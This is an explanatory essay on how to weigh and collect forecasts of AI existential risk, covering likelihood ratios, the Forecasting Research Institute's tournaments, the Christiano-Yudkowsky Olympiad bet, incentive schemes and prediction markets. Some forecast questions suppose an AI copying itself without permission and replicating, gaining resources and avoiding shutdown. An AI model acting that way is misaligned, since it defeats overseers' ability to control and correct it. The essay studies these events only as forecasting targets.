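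Suppose that view *A* implies a 60% chance that an AI system will copy itself to another computer without permission by 2030, while view *B* implies a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result on one view divided by its probability on the other. If the copying happens, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the observer multiplies her earlier odds by it:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

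where *E* is the result. If she was sure that one of the two views was right but had no preference between them, she should now give *A* a 75% chance. If 2030 passes without any such copying, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and she should give *A* about 33%.

Before the result, she gives the copying a 40% chance. Her confidence would rise to 75% if it happened and fall to 33% if it didn't, which averages out to her current 50% (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% ≈ 50%), so she can't expect the result to move her in either direction on average. If both views had given the copying the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities would be 1 and she would learn nothing from the result, however dramatic it was.

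### The search for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find such events. The institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It had 22 participants and lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

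At the end of the study, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a large population living under the permanent control of AI would not have qualified. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, equivalent to nearly eight independent results that each doubled the odds.

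The concerned group started with a median estimate of 25% and the sceptics with 0.10%, and argument alone changed these very little. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change the view of at least one side. The organisers turned 33 of them into precise questions for ten-minute forecasts, and the participants then spent about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. For each question, a participant gave the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers calculated the risk if it didn't happen, since the two must average out to the participant's overall estimate. In their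 example, Alice puts the overall risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and would then put the risk at 28%. If it doesn't, her risk must be

$$\frac{0.20-0.35\times 0.28}{0.65}\approx 15.7\%$$

The organisers scored each question by its value of information, which measures how far the answer would move a person's view on average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. They compared this with the maximum possible value, that of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question has only about 2% of that maximum, but it would have ranked among the concerned group's best.

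The following are group medians. Each is calculated separately, so the figures in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
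| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change mainly as a sign that new evidence had appeared, not as a reason to defer. The question is a poor test for an outside observer, though, because it leaves that evidence unspecified. The groups would also move further apart if the alignment researchers didn't become less worried, because the concerned participants would become more worried while the median sceptic wouldn't react either way.

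The question about replication and shutdown did the most to reduce disagreement between the groups. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems had all three abilities. Some version of it ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

The organisers illustrated its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The organisers combined these into 22%, which makes the expected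 gap about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. They report a larger reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted it back.

Even that point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about 2030. Under Yael's own probabilities, the expected change is zero, because 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% is again 22.9%. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined forecast gives the finding a lower probability than Yael did.

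The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect any question to change their minds. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that finding. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a higher chance would already put today's estimate above 0.1%. A small expected change therefore doesn't mean that the sceptics were ignoring evidence or that the questions were bad.

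Resolving several cruxes might change people's views more than resolving one, but the participants didn't say how they would respond to combinations. An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the results are independent under each view, but evidence that AI seeks power probably goes along with evidence that it can write and deploy other AI systems. The institute's Conditional Trees project addresses part of this problem by using AI experts' forecasts to build a branching set of questions in which each probability depends on the earlier answers. Researchers could therefore use a tree to estimate how much the second finding adds once the first has happened.

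All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events they haven't seen. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median estimate of the risk if that happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the scenario went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it.

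### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already tried to test their disagreement about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects before the most dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky thought progress could be much more abrupt. In November 2021 they found that their forecasts differed on one early event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students.

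*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They staked their credibility rather than money.

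AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped that both the bet and the market would count only AI built before the contest. The two men had sometimes talked instead about AI having the ability by the end of 2025, an easier condition to meet. One reader at first doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms, but the market later resolved to yes and, according to another reader, Christiano confirmed the result.

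Christiano had treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.16/0.08 = 2. He expressed the stakes in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so Yudkowsky gained one bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano's low forecast wouldn't justify favouring Yudkowsky by ten to one, because Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely.

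The result would have favoured Yudkowsky more strongly if he had stated a higher probability. At 40%, the ratio would have been 5. But if no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 0.92/0.60, or about 1.5, instead of 1.1. Christiano had invited him to state a higher figure in advance for this reason. By the same calculation, the actual result favoured the XPT's experts over its superforecasters by 3.7 to 1.

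Even a factor of two may be too much for judging the men's wider views. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested 1.05, partly because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He said they had each thought about it for a few hours, so the bet was an imperfect test of the models behind their forecasts. He had also said he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and in 2025 the gold-winning systems all failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

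The ratio is even weaker evidence about extinction. Yudkowsky's forecast for a gold medal was twice as high as Christiano's, but that doesn't make a gold medal twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one heading for survival. The bet therefore gives no reason to double the odds on the 3% claim, which would raise it to 5.8%.

The medal could affect the extinction estimate indirectly, by making powerful AI seem closer. Christiano had said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Suppose someone makes the same change, and puts the risk of extinction at 20% if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate would rise from 12.5% to 14%. If a sceptic made the same change but put the two risks at 0.2% and 0.1%, his estimate would rise from 0.125% to 0.14%, and they would still disagree by a factor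 of 100.

### Tests that miss the disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the Olympiad because they could agree on how to judge it. Christiano said in advance that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas with heavy investment, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Other questions were relevant to this, but they hadn't identified a disagreement on any of them.

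The same thing happens in research on consciousness. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on part of an adversarial collaboration between rival theories, warns that researchers who look for tests on which every theory makes a prediction may test something peripheral. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction. Its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction, and they can blame the assumptions if it fails.

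Rival views can also predict much the same near future. Both groups in the institute's study thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A sceptic who expects the danger to arrive centuries from now may agree with a concerned participant's forecasts for 2030.

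An event doesn't help separate rival views if people disagree about what it would mean, even when their forecasts of it differ widely. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near, while others thought it would show that people could control very powerful systems. If participants hadn't stated these views beforehand, members of either group could have claimed such growth as support if it happened.

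People may also change their interpretation without meaning to. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to have little effect on their estimates. Yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the study said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory applied. That can be progress, but it can also let both sides keep their original views. Writing down the intended update in advance, as Christiano did, at least makes a later change of interpretation visible.

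Such changes are hard to avoid. In August 2026, for example, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. She had given a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had since settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain their results well enough to write such a paper. She called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

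Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for much more extreme developments such as AI taking over AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She had given a 20% chance to a much messier task, planning a wedding for 100 guests, and AI was still nowhere near doing it.

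Her grades show how well she forecast, but they favour her view over a rival's only if the rival also gave probabilities. If a doubter had given the Olympiad problem a 40% chance of being solved, its solution would favour her view by two to one. If the rival had instead given it 95%, the solution would slightly favour the rival's view.

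## Collecting expert forecasts when no outcome will score them

Most people with opinions about extinction have never written down a probability, so somebody has to ask them for one. The organisers must decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether to let respondents argue with one another, and how to pay for careful work when the forecasts can't be scored against an outcome. These choices affect the answers so much that a reader can't interpret a figure such as 3% without knowing them.

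### Whom to ask

Some organisers survey as many AI researchers as they can. AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, 17% of them replied. In 2023, it contacted a larger pool and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

A low response rate matters if people's views affect whether they answer. Suppose that 30 of every 100 researchers are worried about extinction. If 9 of them reply, along with 8 of the other 70, the response rate is 17%. The worried make up more than half of the sample, so the median respondent is worried even though the median researcher is not. The bias could equally run the other way, and we can't tell which from the replies alone.

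The organisers of the XPT recruited 169 people, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who worked on their forecasts for months. Two analysts decided who counted as an expert by looking at publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, criticised the experts' knowledge in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

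Participants also drop out of long projects. About 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments about extinction, and proposed personality tests to check this. The experts' much closer ties to effective altruism could have had a similar effect.

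When a survey is repeated, the median forecast can move because different people reply, even if nobody has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every month or so. The organisers go back to the same people, so they can see whether individuals have changed their minds and can score their forecasts on the questions that resolve.

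### How to word the question

In the XPT, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant more than 10% of people dying within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for AI extinction. Many participants thought that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that uncontacted tribes alone have about 10,000 members, twice the threshold. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

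Definitions matter just as much for dates. The superforecasters made three forecasts that a journalist could report as their view of when powerful AI will arrive. Their median year for an AI passing the tournament's Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could replace human labour completely or would transform the economy to a similar degree. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070.

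AI Impacts has found that AI researchers' forecasts vary with how a question is framed. In its 2022 survey, one group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, chosen at random, gave a median of 10% for the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so these dates are hard to reconcile.

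The largest known effect of answer format comes from the general public. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was about 5%. When they asked for odds, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference. One commenter thought the format alone was enough to explain it, because people usually see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and see odds in connection with lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% or one in a million, depending on the format.

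An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. The 3% therefore remains open to doubt until somebody asks similar experts for odds.

Participants also received a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The list may have drawn the experts towards 5%, but it can't explain the gap between the groups by itself, because the superforecasters saw the same list and ended at 0.38%.

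### The tournament, stage by stage

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue directly, and in the fourth, each team saw another team's arguments. The teams wrote up their main reasons for and against high estimates.

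Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts on questions with early outcomes and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers paid them for predicting the other participants' answers.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
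| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In the last two rows, the experts are specialists in the risk concerned. As the institute stresses, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, at least in percentage points. But the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear risk, so the tournament didn't reveal a disagreement specific to AI. Either specialists overrate the dangers they study or superforecasters underrate dangers without precedent, or both.

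The groups mostly agreed on questions they could judge from past events. They made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concludes that neither group was stupid and that they disagreed only about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics.

Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among projects to reduce existential risk. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they felt that AI risk had too little funding for its size.

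### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their views much, even among the most active. Some blame the format. McCluskey complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked everyone to work on at least 15. He would have preferred to focus on how suddenly AI would become superhuman and when it would become dangerous. He made some progress with one sceptic, who was very puzzled about how an AI could understand causes, by pointing him to Judea Pearl's work. Another participant, whose team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous users, waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details. A member of a different team maintained that humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world.

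Better discussion might not have helped. When the institute later searched for cruxes on AI alone, the two sides barely changed their views either. Poor discussion can explain why people in the XPT learned little from one another, but it probably doesn't explain why they disagreed so much.

Incentives may also have pushed the forecasts down, since nobody can collect a prize after extinction. Alexander doubts that they mattered much, partly because the organisers didn't pay for the extinction forecasts. Without payment, participants had no financial reason to bet low, but also no financial reason to think carefully about which number was right.

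Different expectations about when AGI will arrive seem to explain only a minor part of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction risk. Among those who answered the survey after the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a gap of about nine times. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold gap. The sixfold figure is rough, because only 23 experts answered the second question and it covered extinction from any cause. In their answers on Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters also doubted the disaster more than the technology.

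A person's general outlook may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A belief that human institutions are fragile would produce that pattern, but technical knowledge of AI wouldn't. If this explanation is right, the arguments between experts and superforecasters about computing power had little to do with why they disagreed.

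In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when an early outcome was less likely to embarrass them. This would help explain the lack of movement, which they say would be puzzling if participants had weighed faint clues with perfect rationality. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

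The first finding is weak evidence for their explanation, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because those participants were wrong about something the organisers could check, although a person can misjudge how many people agree with her and still be right about AI.

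Some of the forecasts soon proved wrong. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. Yet when the institute asked some participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their estimates. The tournament persuaded Alexander to lower his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to 20% or 25%.

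### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The XPT used a method called reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. In its basic form, the organiser divides forecasters into two teams at random, takes the median forecast of each team, and pays everyone according to how close the two medians are.

Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and everyone earns $50 minus 10 cents times the square of the gap between the team medians, in percentage points. Team A's answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 20%, with a median of 3%. Team B's are 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 6% and 10%, with a median of 5%. The gap is two points, so everyone loses 40 cents and earns $49.60.

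A forecaster in team A doesn't know what team B will say. If she expects its members to work hard at finding the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to do the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Since the payment doesn't depend on any event, the organiser can use the method for outcomes a century away and for policies nobody will adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper advocating the method, argues that it would be worth using even if it improved planning only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

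In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea twice. In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions with checkable outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, the second earned money for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, and the third, a control group, had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. The second group also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as the first.

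This is good evidence that predicting other people can motivate careful work. Lehmann points out, however, that the predictions in the study were not reciprocal. The recruits were predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were more skilled and whom the researchers scored against the truth, so the recruits had good reason to treat those answers as a stand-in for the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other's forecasts about the year 2100 don't have that reason. Skilled forecasters might also be better at coordinating their answers.

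In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, and both teams expected the policies to differ greatly in their effects. No outcome can settle such causal claims, so the study showed the method was practical but could not show that the estimates were accurate.

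The arithmetic that lets the method work without an outcome also prevents it from detecting errors that the teams share. If every forecaster in the example had added ten points, the medians would be 13% and 15%, and everybody would still get $49.60. Forecasters who have read the same books and trust the same people can all make the same mistake and still receive full pay.

The method can also penalize someone for knowing more than others. Suppose a member of team A has unpublished evidence that the risk is 20%. If she convinces her team and team B stays at 5%, the gap is 15 points and her pay falls to $27.50. She would earn more by keeping quiet. This is a serious drawback on a subject where a few specialists may know something important.

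Publishing the first tournament's results makes a second tournament harder to interpret. Participants could look up the earlier medians of 3% and 0.38% and would know that others could too, so copying those figures would be an easy way to predict the group. If the new medians matched the old ones, that might show only that everyone had read the first report.

In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Those who predicted others more accurately tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. If predicting other people's forecasts well is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to favour the low estimates.

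There are reasons to doubt that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found the two groups about equally accurate on questions about real events whose outcomes were known early.

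### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, tries to protect the person who knows something unusual. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If she chose answer *k*, her score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

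where *x̄ⱼ* is the share of respondents who chose answer *j*, *ȳⱼ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *yⱼ* is her own prediction and *α* is a positive weight that the organiser picks. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. The second is largest, at zero, when her predictions are exactly right.

Surprisingly common answers are rewarded because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. In Lehmann's example, 20% of the papers submitted to a journal are good, and its harsh reviewers like 40% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. Before reading a paper, a reviewer expects 16% of her colleagues to like it. If she likes it herself, she should raise this to 25%, and if she dislikes it, she should lower it to about 14%. Even reviewers who like a good paper will therefore underestimate its popularity, expecting 25% of their colleagues to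 like it when 40% do.

Now let a large panel read a good paper, so that 40% of the reviewers recommend publishing it. The geometric mean of their predictions is about 18%. With *α* at 1, a reviewer who recommends it and predicts 25% scores

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.179}+0.4\ln\frac{0.25}{0.40}+0.6\ln\frac{0.75}{0.60}\approx 0.81-0.05\approx 0.75$$

A reviewer who disliked the paper and says so loses here, because "reject" scores −0.30 on the first term. But she couldn't have known that the paper was good. Given what she knew, her expected score was 0.01 for "reject" and −0.24 for "publish". The reviewer who liked it could expect 0.20 for "publish" and −0.12 for "reject". Each reviewer therefore has a higher expected score for telling the truth, provided that everyone else does too.

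The calculation also works only if all the reviewers start from the same beliefs, here that 20% of papers are good and that reviewers make mistakes at known rates. Experts and superforecasters disagree about such things before they look at any particular evidence. Lehmann notes that respondents in published data often start from very different beliefs. The method also requires a fixed list of answers, so an organiser who wanted a probability of extinction would have to offer a set of ranges.

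In a 2019 study of energy prices, experts chose among ranges of price changes, and the researchers scored their choices with Prelec's formula. For oil in Australia, forecasts of a rise of 11% to 25% and of 51% or more would both have scored well, but a forecast in the range between them would have had a negative score. No sensible measure of accuracy could rank the forecasts this way, and Lehmann takes the result as a sign that the method's assumptions had failed.

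### Why Lehmann does not yet recommend these methods

Lehmann concluded that he could not yet recommend any of the schemes in his review for use in science, policy or business. The argument for most of them is a mathematical proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proofs rarely rule out other equilibria in which people earn as much or more. For example, if all the reviewers agreed to reject every paper, they would earn at least as much as they would by reading the papers.

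In a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues, online workers played a simple game in which each received a private signal and earned money when their reports matched in certain ways. The workers soon settled on an equilibrium in which they coordinated on false reports that paid more. A group paid a flat fee reported more truthfully. This was a harsh test because cheating was easy and honest reporting took no effort, but it shows that rewarding people for matching reports can produce less truthful answers than paying them a flat fee.

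Other experiments avoid this by telling people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring rule. This often works. In one experiment, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give 77% of their earnings, while people whose donations were real gave 44%. A third group, asked the hypothetical question but told that Prelec's method would reward honesty, said they would give 47%. But the respondents never learned the formula, so the result shows the effect of the claim rather than the formula. The claim may also be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too. Experienced forecasters would probably ask how the scoring works.

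Lehmann therefore prefers rules that people can understand, and says the results should be compared with unpaid answers, which are often quite good. Some evidence favours the simpler rules. A 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their judgments of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. This study is closer to the problem of forecasting extinction than most of the experiments are, but it doesn't remove the danger that forecasters share the same errors.

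Choice-matching is a simple rule that pairs a distant question with a near one whose outcome can be scored. In Lehmann's illustration, respondents forecast how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's pay depends on her own accuracy on the 2030 question and on the average accuracy, on that same question, of those who gave the same answer as her about 2100. A sceptic who pretended to be an enthusiast would tie her pay to people whose near-term forecasts she thinks are wrong.

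The rule requires the two beliefs to be closely linked, and organisers can misjudge whether they are. When researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation, only 54% of respondents thought that people who favoured one would favour the other, and 25% expected the opposite. For extinction from AI, a suitable near-term question may not exist. The XPT's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. If a sceptic claimed to be worried, her pay would therefore depend on people whose near-term forecasts were much like her own.

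## Reading prediction markets and forecasting platforms on distant events

Prediction markets have no organiser who chooses the forecasters and designs their rewards. Anyone with money can trade, and the traders pay one another.

The usual prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it costs 20 cents and a trader gives the event a 30% chance. The contract is worth 30 cents to her on average, so she buys, and the price rises if enough people do the same. Someone who gives the event a 10% chance sells contracts instead. For each one, the exchange holds the buyer's 20 cents and 80 cents from the seller, who gets the full dollar if the event doesn't happen. Trading slows once nobody sees enough profit in moving the price further, and observers can then read a price of 20 cents as roughly a 20% chance.

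Prediction market prices have a fairly good record on short-term questions. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) cites promising results for elections, the spread of infectious diseases and whether scientific experiments would replicate. But good forecasters can still exploit mistakes in the prices. FutureSearch's AI bets on Kalshi, a real-money market, wherever its forecasts suggest the price is wrong. Its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% in about three months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A developer at another AI forecasting firm turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, though this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and was probably partly luck.

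Kalshi's traders risk real money, while Manifold's trade the same kind of contract with play money. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into one forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the combined human forecast on 177 resolved Metaculus questions a Brier score of 0.0952, where lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

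### A stake that waits until 2050

Take a contract that pays $1 if some event happens by the end of 2050, 24 years away, on an exchange that pays no interest on deposits. A trader who can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere would multiply her money by 1.04²⁴, or about 2.56, in that time. She is sure that the event is impossible and considers selling "yes" at a price of *p* dollars. She must put in 1 − *p* and will get $1 back, so the trade beats the bank only if

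$$\frac{1}{1-p}\ge 2.56,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p\ge 1-\frac{1}{2.56}\approx 0.61$$

She therefore won't sell for less than about 61 cents, even though she thinks the contract is worthless. Someone certain the event will happen won't pay more than 39 cents, because 39 cents in the bank would also grow to $1. No price suits them both, even though they completely disagree about the event.

The seller's minimum is about 4 cents for a contract that lasts one year and 95 cents for one that runs to 2100, so even a one-year market can't be used to tell a 3% risk from no risk. Paying interest on deposits lowers this minimum, but removes it only if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere. If the exchange invested the dollar at 3% a year and gave the winner the proceeds, the minimum for a contract running to 2050 would still be about 21 cents.

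Traders can sell a contract before it resolves. Someone who buys at 20 cents might sell at 30 a year later. Her profit depends on what other traders believe by then, so she may buy a contract she thinks is overpriced if she expects their enthusiasm to grow.

Two people who trust each other can also bet without depositing anything. Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky have a bet running until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically enough, for better or worse. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he himself judges whether this has plausibly happened. That may work between two people who value their reputations, but a public market can't rely on a bettor to judge the outcome.

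### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus users stake no money, so the lockup doesn't affect them. About 1,800 have forecast a date for "weakly general" AI and about 1,900 for the first "general" AI. Neither question uses the definition of AGI as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

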